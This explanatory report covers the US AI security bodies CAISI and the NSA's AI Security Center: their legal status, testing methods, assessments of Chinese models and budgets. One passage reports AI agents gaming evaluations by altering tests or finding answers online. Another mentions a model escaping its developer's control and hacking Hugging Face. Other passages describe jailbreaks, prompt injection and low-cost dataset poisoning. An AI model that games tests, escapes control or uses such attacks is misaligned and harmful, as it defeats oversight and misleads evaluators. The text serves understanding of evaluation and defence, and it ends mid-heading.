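# The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the NSA AI Security Center, and the gaps in federal AI security oversight

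## The two centers and their place in government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the Artificial Intelligence Security Center (AISC) do most of the US government's technical work on the security of advanced AI, but neither is a regulator. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models, mostly commercial ones, and helps companies agree on technical standards. AISC is part of the National Security Agency, and its job is to protect the AI that the military, the intelligence agencies and their contractors rely on.

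Much of the contrast between the two centers comes from their parent agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, is the government's measurement and standards agency. It maintains the country's reference units for quantities such as mass and time, and works with companies on specifications for products as varied as building materials and encryption. NIST has very little power to order a private company to do anything. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts and analyzes foreign communications. It also protects national security systems, which are the information systems the government uses for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified work.

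### Standards, evaluation, regulation, investigation and enforcement

Arguments about AI oversight often treat standards, tests, rules, investigations and penalties as one thing. The two centers work on standards and tests.

Writing a standard means settling on a technical practice, such as a common procedure for checking whether a model will help someone break into a computer network. A voluntary standard is binding only if a law, a contract or a regulator adopts it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold or how secure it is, and its findings have no legal force of their own. A regulator writes rules that companies have to follow. Enforcement means making companies comply through fines, orders or lawsuits, and the agency that wrote the rules often handles enforcement too.

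The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration holds several of these powers at once. In a November 2026 comparison, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* described how the agency crashes cars with dummies inside them into walls, analyzes and publishes the results, and then sets national safety standards. Those standards are binding, unlike most NIST standards. CAISI has only the testing part of that job. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsors the bill to write CAISI into law, told a January 2026 hearing that its evaluations were essential to a "regulatory toolbox" for sectoral regulators, the agencies that already oversee particular industries. On that view, CAISI supplies the evaluations and other agencies decide whether to use them. Transformer's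 *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the center's experts.

An investigation starts after an AI incident, which broadly means an event in which an AI system causes harm or unauthorized access, is itself compromised, or comes close to any of these. Bills in Congress define the term in different ways. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that it had lost control of a model, which then hacked Hugging Face, a company that provides open-source AI tools. An investigative body would determine what caused such an event and recommend changes, but it would not write rules or impose penalties. It would probably need a way to get evidence from an unwilling company. The usual way is an administrative subpoena, a demand for documents or testimony that an agency issues under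 a statute and a court can enforce.

The ROOT CAUSE Act, a House bill of November 2026, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board to determine what caused major cyber incidents and suggest ways to prevent a repeat. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board could not regulate or enforce rules, and its findings would not expose anyone to civil or criminal liability. Neither CAISI's list of tasks nor AISC's statute includes investigating incidents.

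### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up CAISI inside NIST in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, after President Biden's October 30 executive order on AI. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, its original aims were to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and convene a consortium on responsible AI development. Leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. President Trump revoked Biden's order within a week of returning to office in January 2025, but the institute continued to operate.

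On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Accounts differ on how much changed beyond the name. Investing News Network saw a sharp departure from the Biden-era approach. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the center's main role as more or less the same, since it would still evaluate models, draft guidance and serve as industry's main contact in the government. FedScoop's reading fits the center's duties better, although the emphasis did shift toward foreign competition.

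On its website, under the heading NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's newest name, the agency gives it six tasks:

1. Develop guidelines and best practices with other parts of NIST for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards.
2. Arrange voluntary agreements with the companies that build or evaluate AI, and take charge of unclassified testing for capabilities that could threaten national security. These are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.
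3. Lead assessments of what American and adversary AI systems can do, of how widely foreign systems are in use, and of the state of international competition.
4. Look for security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system or hidden behaviors that a particular input sets off.
5. Coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the intelligence agencies, both on methods of evaluation and on evaluations themselves.
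6. Represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and work with NIST staff to secure US dominance of international AI standards.

Under the voluntary agreements in the second task, developers give the government access to their models without being legally required to. These are mainly developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The phrase "demonstrable risks" is somewhat open to interpretation. The three examples given all concern dangerous technical knowledge or attacks, and none covers loss of human control over an AI system, which many researchers consider a serious risk. The sixth task is also in slight tension with the second, because the office is supposed to defend the overseas interests of the American companies whose products it tests.

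### CAISI's legal basis

No statute authorizes CAISI as of early December 2026. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported in June that the center lacked formal authorization from Congress. Obernolte's bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would amend an earlier law "to establish a center on artificial intelligence", which suggests that the law does not already provide for one. The House Science Committee approved the bill in late June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that no part of the package had reached the House floor, and Obernolte was then hoping for a vote in December. Congress often attaches such measures to the annual defense bill, but that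 bill was also unfinished. Lawmakers were still circulating language to attach to it as of December 1, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

CAISI is one way the Commerce Department has chosen to organize NIST's work on AI standards, and a future secretary could choose another. Congress funds the center, with $10 million in fiscal 2026 according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, but an appropriation does not establish an office in law or fix its duties, as an authorization would. NIST as a whole does have a statutory role in AI standards under section 278h-1 of title 15 of the US Code, which Congress added through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, according to the notes to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. That section assigns the work to NIST without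 creating a separate AI center.

As a result, the executive branch can rename, redirect or move the center without asking Congress. It renamed the center in 2025 with a press statement. In April 2026 the White House removed a newly chosen director, Collin Burns, after four days. His replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to its science and cybersecurity chiefs. In November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, reporting that officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

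Both accounts rely on unnamed officials, so the exact reporting line remains uncertain. Some critics fear that findings could be softened to suit the tech industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the center prominence and perhaps money. A statute could have settled where the center belongs and what it must do, though it would not necessarily have prevented these changes, since agency heads have wide discretion over their staff. Obernolte similarly argued at the January hearing that it is unhealthy for each new administration to set up a new agency and that the work needs a long-term mission.

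### AISC and section 6504

AISC also began as an announcement by Army General Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, who said in September 2023 that the agency would bring its scattered work on AI security together in one center. A year later his successor, Air Force General Timothy Haugh, said the center's purposes were to protect the intellectual property in AI models and to defend the models so that people use them properly. The Defense Department's *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology*, which reported Haugh's remarks, described the center as the NSA's focal point for best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks.

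Congress then wrote AISC into law, which it has not done for CAISI. The Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025 became law on December 23, 2024, as part of that year's defense authorization act. Section 6504 required the NSA Director to establish an Artificial Intelligence Security Center within 90 days, by March 23, 2025. The center already existed, so the section mainly turned a director's initiative into a legal duty. It also placed the center in the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies on cyber defense.

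*Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center*, a page in AGORA's public database of AI laws, contains the full text. The text is short and gives the center two specific functions.

The first function is to develop guidance "to prevent or mitigate counter-artificial intelligence techniques". The term covers techniques for extracting information about an AI system's behavior or characteristics, or for learning how to manipulate the system, when the purpose is to subvert the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that system or an adjacent one. Subverting these means exposing secrets, corrupting data or behavior, or disrupting a service. The definition would cover an attacker who queries a military image classifier thousands of times to learn which patterns it misreads, then paints those patterns on a truck. It would not cover damage from a model's own unexpected behavior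 with no attacker involved, so the function is mainly about attacks on AI systems.

The second function is to promote secure ways of adopting AI among managers of national security systems and "elements of the defense industrial base", meaning the companies that supply the military. A hospital, a bank or a consumer software company falls outside both groups unless it also does defense work. The word "promote" gives the center no authority to require anything of either group.

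A third clause adds "such other functions as the Director considers appropriate". This broad wording lets the NSA Director assign the center new work without returning to Congress, which is useful in a fast-changing field. The director's role in AI has grown since 2024. For example, the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director determine which models are "covered frontier models" because of their cyber capabilities. But the clause only expands what the center may do on the director's behalf and does not require AI developers to provide models, documents or witnesses.

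Section 6504 also lets the director close the center on or after December 23, 2027, three years after the law's enactment. At least six months before closing it, the director must send the congressional intelligence committees a report explaining the reasons, including the center's effectiveness, its priority and what else the resources could support. To close the center on the earliest possible date, the director would have to submit the report by June 23, 2027.

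The committees receive notice and reasons but do not vote. If they objected, they would have to persuade the director or get new legislation passed within those six months. The center continues unless a director acts to end it. AISC's legal protection is therefore fairly strong until the end of 2027 and mostly procedural after that, which is still more than CAISI has.

### The September 2026 naming order

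On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". It tells federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reported that Trump had raised the idea a week earlier at the UN General Assembly, arguing that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

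Both centers changed their names. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). AISC appears on the NSA's website as the Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC).

The order, reproduced in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence from section 9401(3) of title 15. That definition covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives that people have set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. It probably includes an ordinary spam filter. Researchers and companies generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect well beyond human ability. The change of name did not alter either center's remit.

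The older names persist because a president can choose the executive branch's vocabulary but cannot amend an act of Congress. The order applies only as far as the law permits, and it leaves earlier regulations, contracts and presidential actions unchanged. Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, a lawyer's analysis from the day after the signing, likewise concluded that existing legal definitions were unchanged for now. Section 6504 still requires an "Artificial Intelligence Security Center", and renaming the center does not count as closing it. By contrast, no statute fixes CAISI's name, so CAISSI is its official name in every sense, and the older one survives mainly through habit and the debate over Obernolte's bill. Even the NIST page for CAISSI still lists a "CAISI Assessment" among its news items.

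The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose legislative language for a federal definition of super intelligence and any matching changes to existing laws. Only Congress could enact such a proposal, and it seems unlikely to. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in early December that the next Congress would not use the term for AI in general. Giella also found both terms in use on the websites of the State and Energy Departments.

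### The centers compared

| | CAISI | AISC |
|---|---|---|
| **Parent department** | Commerce, through NIST | Defense, through the NSA |
| **Legal basis** | No authorizing statute; a Commerce Department decision, within NIST's general role in AI standards | Section 6504 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025 |
| **Whom it serves** | AI developers, for whom it is the main federal contact, and other federal agencies | Managers of national security systems and companies in the defense industrial base |
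| **Classified or unclassified work** | Leads unclassified evaluations, and coordinates with the intelligence agencies | The statute sets no level; the center draws on NSA intelligence and helps protect systems that include classified ones |

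## How the Commerce center tests models and writes standards

CAISI cannot order a company to hand over a model, so its tests of unreleased American models depend on agreements with the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, when the center was still the AI Safety Institute, giving it access to major new models before and after public release. On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these built on earlier partnerships that the parties had renegotiated to reflect Secretary Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, the White House's July 2025 list of recommended federal policies. The earlier partners, which the announcement does not name, presumably include OpenAI and Anthropic.

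The announcement also doesn't specify what either side may refuse. Since the agreements are voluntary, a developer can presumably decline to submit a model, submit it with its safeguards in place, or stop taking part. It can also release a model without waiting for CAISI's results or acting on them. CAISI can decline to test a model, but developers don't need its approval to release one.

Later in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the new agreements, Transformer reported. The agreements still seem to be in effect. Two people familiar with the center's work told Transformer in the summer that it was still testing frontier models as before.

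### How CAISI runs an evaluation

CAISI keeps most of its results on American models confidential, so its methods are clearest in its published reports on Chinese models, which include American models for comparison.

CAISI gets access to the models it evaluates through memoranda of understanding. According to a March 2026 slide presentation (NIST, 2026), these provide privileged access to models before and after release, confidential sharing of results, and a waiver of the developer's terms of service. The waiver matters because those terms usually forbid jailbreaking, or writing prompts that get around a model's safeguards. CAISI's evaluators jailbreak models to find out how easily someone else could. Access after release is useful because developers keep changing their models and outsiders keep finding new attacks.

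Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. When a model refuses to write an attack program, evaluators learn about its safeguards but not whether it could have written the program. CAISI tries to measure capability separately because someone who later defeats the safeguards gets the model's full capability.

AI models can have two layers of safeguards, and CAISI does not always remove both for its tests. Model-level safeguards are refusals that the developer has trained into the model. System-level safeguards are separate programs, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests or answers. For the capability tests in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards off, a form of access that ordinary customers lack. It left the model-level safeguards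 on, so its scores may understate what the models could do without any safeguards.

The center runs a few kinds of tests. Automated benchmarks, which are standardized sets of tasks with a scoring method, measure general skill in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. National security evaluations measure cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. Other tests measure how easily an attacker can take control of an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or an email account.

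ExploitBench, a public benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, gives an idea of how a cyber test works. It contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw. It has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful attack it can. A program checks for 16 signs of progress, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker likes, and the model's score is the percentage of these it achieves across all the vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Opus 4.8 38.1%.

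CAISI can draw on specialists from other agencies for its evaluations through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chairs. In March 2026 the other members were the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. The agreements allow testing in classified environments. The taskforce also passes findings to national security agencies for use in their own work.

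The developer gets the results confidentially and can use them to improve its safeguards. NIST described the aim as "voluntary product improvements", so the company decides whether to fix a problem. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. Very few have led to a public report. NIST lists two joint pre-deployment evaluations with the UK's AI institute from before the center was renamed in 2025, but most of the detailed reports since then concern Chinese models.

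### What the published evaluations found

CAISI doesn't need an agreement with developers to test most Chinese models because the models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. The center runs each model on its own cloud servers, then reproduces some of the developer's published scores to check that it has set the model up properly.

In September 2025, the center published its first major report of this kind, on several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. A second evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, followed on May 1, 2026 (CAISI, 2026). It used nine benchmarks across cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and the center chose them before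 seeing the results.

To turn many scores into one number, CAISI borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and a higher chance when its ability is greater. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Under this method, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

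CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. By DeepSeek's own figures, its model matched American models that were only about two months old. The difference comes mainly from the choice of tests. The table shows some scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
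|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 39% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% | 42% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported software faults | 81% | 79% | 74% | 75% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Advanced high school mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% | 99% |

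On the well-known public benchmarks, the Chinese models came close to the American ones, and in mathematics they beat Opus 4.6. They fell well behind on the cyber challenges and on PortBench, which CAISI built and has kept private. Developers have more trouble training for a private test, and its answers are less likely to leak into the training data. That is a good reason to trust PortBench more, although outsiders cannot check its tasks. The eight-month figure also depends on which benchmarks CAISI includes and on its equal weighting of the five domains, so it is best read as rough.

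DeepSeek V4 Pro did better on cost than DeepSeek's earlier models. CAISI compared it on seven benchmarks with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five, and across all seven it ranged from 53% less expensive to 41% more expensive. This is some evidence that CAISI doesn't publish only unflattering results about Chinese models, which its mandate to assess the competition with China could tempt it to do.

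The GLM-5.2 assessment covered security and safeguards as well as capability. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and its cyber capability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored well below Opus 4.6 on PortBench. On ExploitBench it scored 21.4%, a little over half of Opus 4.8's result.

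GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on how a request was worded. CAISI gave the model 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even when evaluators added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building a working attack but state no bad intent. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did.

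To test agent security, CAISI put GLM-5.2 in a simulated office with made-up emails, calendar entries and documents, and hid an attacker's instructions among them. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. CAISI then used an automated system that keeps modifying an attack until it succeeds, which is more realistic because a serious attacker would also adapt. These attacks took longer to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but not as long as against the American models.

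The assessment has two limits. CAISI did not test the version that Z.ai hosts for its own customers, which may have additional safeguards. The safeguard results also measure only how hard the model is to misuse through prompts. Because its weights are open, someone with the skill to modify the model can download it and remove its refusals.

In a fourth evaluation, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested only the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026. They gave the model initial access to a deliberately vulnerable simulated company network and had it attempt a 32-step attack. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. This shows the model can complete the attack, though ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate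 precisely.

### How cheating distorts a score

CAISI has also found that agents sometimes cheat on evaluations, and NIST described this research in March 2026. Cheating here means getting credit for a task without using the skill it is meant to measure, whether or not the agent intends to deceive. An agent on a coding benchmark might look up the fix that human programmers published years ago, or alter the tests so that faulty code passes. In a cybersecurity challenge, it might find the answer in an online walkthrough.

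Cheating can have a large effect on a score. If an agent solves 50 of 100 equally difficult tasks properly and cheats successfully on another ten, its score rises from 50% to 60%, and its odds of success rise from 1 to 1.5. On CAISI's scale that is a gain of about 70 points, more than the 51 points that separated DeepSeek V4 Pro from GPT-5.4 mini. A model that cheats more than another could therefore rank above it without being more capable.

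Cheating can also hide a capability. If an agent finds the answer online, the evaluator does not learn whether it could have broken into the system itself. This may be the more serious problem for a national security test. Because of cheating, a score may overstate or understate what the agent can do.

Evaluators can cut off internet access, remove old solutions from the test environment and read the record of the agent's actions. They can also keep the tasks private, as CAISI does with PortBench. This makes it harder for a model to use answers it has memorized or could find online, but it does not stop an agent from tampering with the scoring. Published scores are therefore more informative when evaluators state what the agent could access and how they checked for cheating.

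CAISI also gets private tests from outside organizations under research agreements separate from its memoranda with frontier developers. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that it has 600 questions on chemistry with both legitimate and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the benchmark's developers had held back the data so that models would not have seen the questions before.

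### How guidance becomes a standard

CAISI draws on its testing experience when it writes guidance. In early 2026 it released draft guidelines (NIST AI 800-2) on running automated evaluations that produce valid, reproducible results. Two related NIST publications cover statistical analysis of evaluation results (AI 800-3) and monitoring of deployed AI systems (AI 800-4). As of March, NIST was also planning guidelines on agent security and on preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a competitor's model.

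Guidance of this kind usually starts with workshops or a public request for information. CAISI received about 400 submissions in response to its request on agent security. NIST staff then write a draft, invite comments for a fixed period and revise it. The final document is official advice that companies can follow in full, in part or not at all.

To become a formal voluntary standard, a text normally has to pass through a standards development organization. These are mostly private bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, in which companies, governments and other experts agree on a common specification. The process often takes years, and NIST is trying to shorten it with "zero drafts". It publishes an outline, turns it into a full text with help from interested parties, and submits that text as a starting point to a standards body, which can still change or reject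 it. The first two zero drafts cover the testing of AI systems and the documentation of datasets and models.

A government contract can make a finished standard binding. An agency buying an AI system can require bidders to test it by a particular method and report the results. A bidder that refuses will probably lose the sale. Once the requirement is in a signed contract, the supplier is legally bound to meet it, though the standard remains voluntary for everyone else.

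CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government. It covers USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and compare AI tools. According to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*, CAISI will help develop guidelines for assessing a system before deployment, tools for measuring its performance afterward, and other resources for procurement. For instance, an agency could use them to check whether a chatbot reliably handles the agency's kind of casework before buying it.

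The GSA agreement does not by itself require any supplier to pass a CAISI test. GSA or the purchasing agency would have to write that requirement into its contracts. Even then, it would apply only to companies that want federal business, and mainly to the products they sell to the government. A developer could meet every contract term and still use an experimental model however it liked, as long as it was not selling that model.

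### Budget, staff and leadership

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ mostly in what they count. In November the Associated Press used the center's regular funding, a $10 million appropriation. Transformer gave about $15 million because it added half of a $10 million loan that the center is spreading over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for technology projects.

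Some accounts put the center's budget at $55 million, which is far too high by either way of counting. That figure most likely covers NIST's wider work on AI research and measurement, of which CAISI is one part. Several bills would raise the center's funding, but none had become law by early December 2026.

The center is small, and the Associated Press reported that it had lost staff during the year. Its reputation comes largely from the quality of its staff, which Transformer described as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, previously led work at OpenAI on aligning language models with human intentions.

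Experience at a leading AI company has also been a liability. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cited a Washington Post report that the White House removed Collin Burns after four days as director, when it realized he had worked for Anthropic, which was in an open dispute with the administration. It is reasonable to be concerned when someone moves from a company to the office that tests its products, but relatively few people know how to evaluate frontier models, and many of them have worked for a frontier developer. The center will find it harder to recruit if a past job at an out-of-favor company disqualifies candidates.

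Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official and later a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. He resigned in July after about three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that a Commerce Department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim. NIST Director Arvind Raman, who took over as acting director, had reportedly spent several weeks assessing candidates for the permanent post.

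### The June 2026 order to stop publishing

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies implemented Executive Order 14409. The order, which President Trump had signed a week earlier, provides for a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarizing the Journal's account, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to continue its internal evaluations and its work with other agencies.

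Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported a larger role for the NSA in protecting critical systems, but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

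The order clearly did not ban all of CAISI's work, because the center continued to publish. CAISI (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17, more than five weeks after the Journal's report. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared the same month. In October, the center, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued voluntary guidance on handling AI incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The DualChem benchmark also came out that month.

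The pause probably had not ended by July, when agencies were still implementing the executive order. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalized its voluntary testing framework only in August and had not published it by September. The two July assessments therefore seem to have been exceptions, or outside the order's scope from the beginning.

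Both reports concerned Chinese open-weight models. This fits an order that covers American frontier models but leaves room for reports on foreign competitors, which the AI Action Plan specifically encourages. It would also fit an arrangement in which officials approve each report separately. The absence of new reports on American models does not settle the matter, because CAISI had published very few before June.

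The Associated Press wrote in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking why in August. The claim about publishing is too broad, given the guidance and the benchmark that appeared in October, but it may well be accurate for assessments of individual models after July. In late November, the center's page still featured the GLM-5.2 report among its news, four months after the report's release. On the available evidence, the order restricts what the public learns about particular models much more than it restricts CAISI's testing or standards work.

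### Comparison with the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute does similar work with far more money. The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer wrote that the institute had almost six times CAISI's funding. The ratios differ because the Associated Press used CAISI's $10 million appropriation and Transformer used the $15 million that includes the loan. Both imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million a year. Transformer also reported that the institute had more than three times CAISI's staff, but didn't give a headcount for either.

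Extra staff allow the British institute to test more models and spend longer on each. The reports that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, offer some evidence of the result. They list several vulnerabilities that the institute found but, as Transformer noted, none from CAISI.

This comparison probably makes CAISI look less productive than it is. Its memoranda provide for sharing results confidentially, and developers decide which outside testers to credit and for what. CAISI may have found problems that the companies fixed quietly. It may also have focused on measuring dangerous capabilities, work that would not show up in a list of vulnerabilities. Still, outsiders can judge the British findings because they are public, but must take most of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations on trust.

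The institute has no direct regulatory powers either, and companies give it access voluntarily. Transformer attributed its greater influence partly to its connections within government. The institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defense agency, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. CAISI has its own links to other agencies through the TRAINS taskforce, but it has had less say in major decisions about frontier models. The two bodies have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and testing, so CAISI benefits somewhat from the larger British budget. CAISI has $10 million a year in regular funding, and joint evaluations like the one of Kimi K3 are probably among the cheaper ways for it to do more.

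## How the NSA center protects AI systems

On its website, the NSA defines AI security as protecting systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". The definition mainly concerns attacks, theft and damage, and covers training data and training software as well as finished models. AISC's work therefore starts earlier in a model's development than that of CAISI, which mostly tests models that developers have already trained.

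Data poisoning is tampering with an AI system's training data so that the system learns the wrong thing. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses. If the owner of a listed site lets its domain name expire, an attacker can buy the name and put different images at the same addresses. Anyone who downloads the dataset afterward gets the attacker's images. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which AISC wrote with two other US agencies and three from allied countries, put the cost of poisoning a dataset this way at roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some.

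A system does the wrong thing when, for example, an AI assistant obeys an instruction hidden in an email and forwards confidential files to an outside address. This kind of attack is called prompt injection, and CAISI tried it in its simulated office.

An attacker can work out what was in a system's training data by studying enough of its answers. The theft of a model's weights is probably a bigger loss, because the thief can run the model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards.

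Spies can learn a developer's secrets without hacking it. In October 2026, prosecutors accused a Saudi software engineer at OpenAI of hiding a recording device in an office the company used for confidential meetings, as Frudd (2026) reported in *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*. The allegation is unproven and doesn't involve stolen model weights, but it shows why protecting a developer also requires vetting staff and securing buildings.

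### From foreign intelligence to public guidance

AISC starts with what the NSA learns about foreign hackers. If NSA analysts discover that a foreign intelligence service has found a new way to copy model weights from cloud servers, AISC can work out which American systems are exposed and warn the companies through the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. Companies can also report attacks they have seen on their own networks. Later, AISC can publish general advice for everyone else without revealing how the NSA found out.

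Outsiders see only the last of these steps. The public guidance also relies heavily on open research. The poisoning costs, for instance, come from 2023 work by industry specialists. AISC's private warnings may be far more specific and useful, but there is little public evidence to judge them by.

NSA's *Press Releases & Statements* shows AI security guidance going back to November 2023, shortly after the agency announced the center. The early documents covered how to develop and deploy AI systems securely, while more recent ones have dealt with particular problems. In March 2026, the agency published advice on the AI supply chain, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026). The advice covers six components: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services (TechInformed, *NSA and allies issue AI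 supply chain risk guidance*). On April 30, the agency joined Australia's cyber agency and others in releasing guidance on AI agents (NSA, 2026), and in October it joined CAISI in issuing the guidance on AI incidents.

### What the data security guidance tells operators to do

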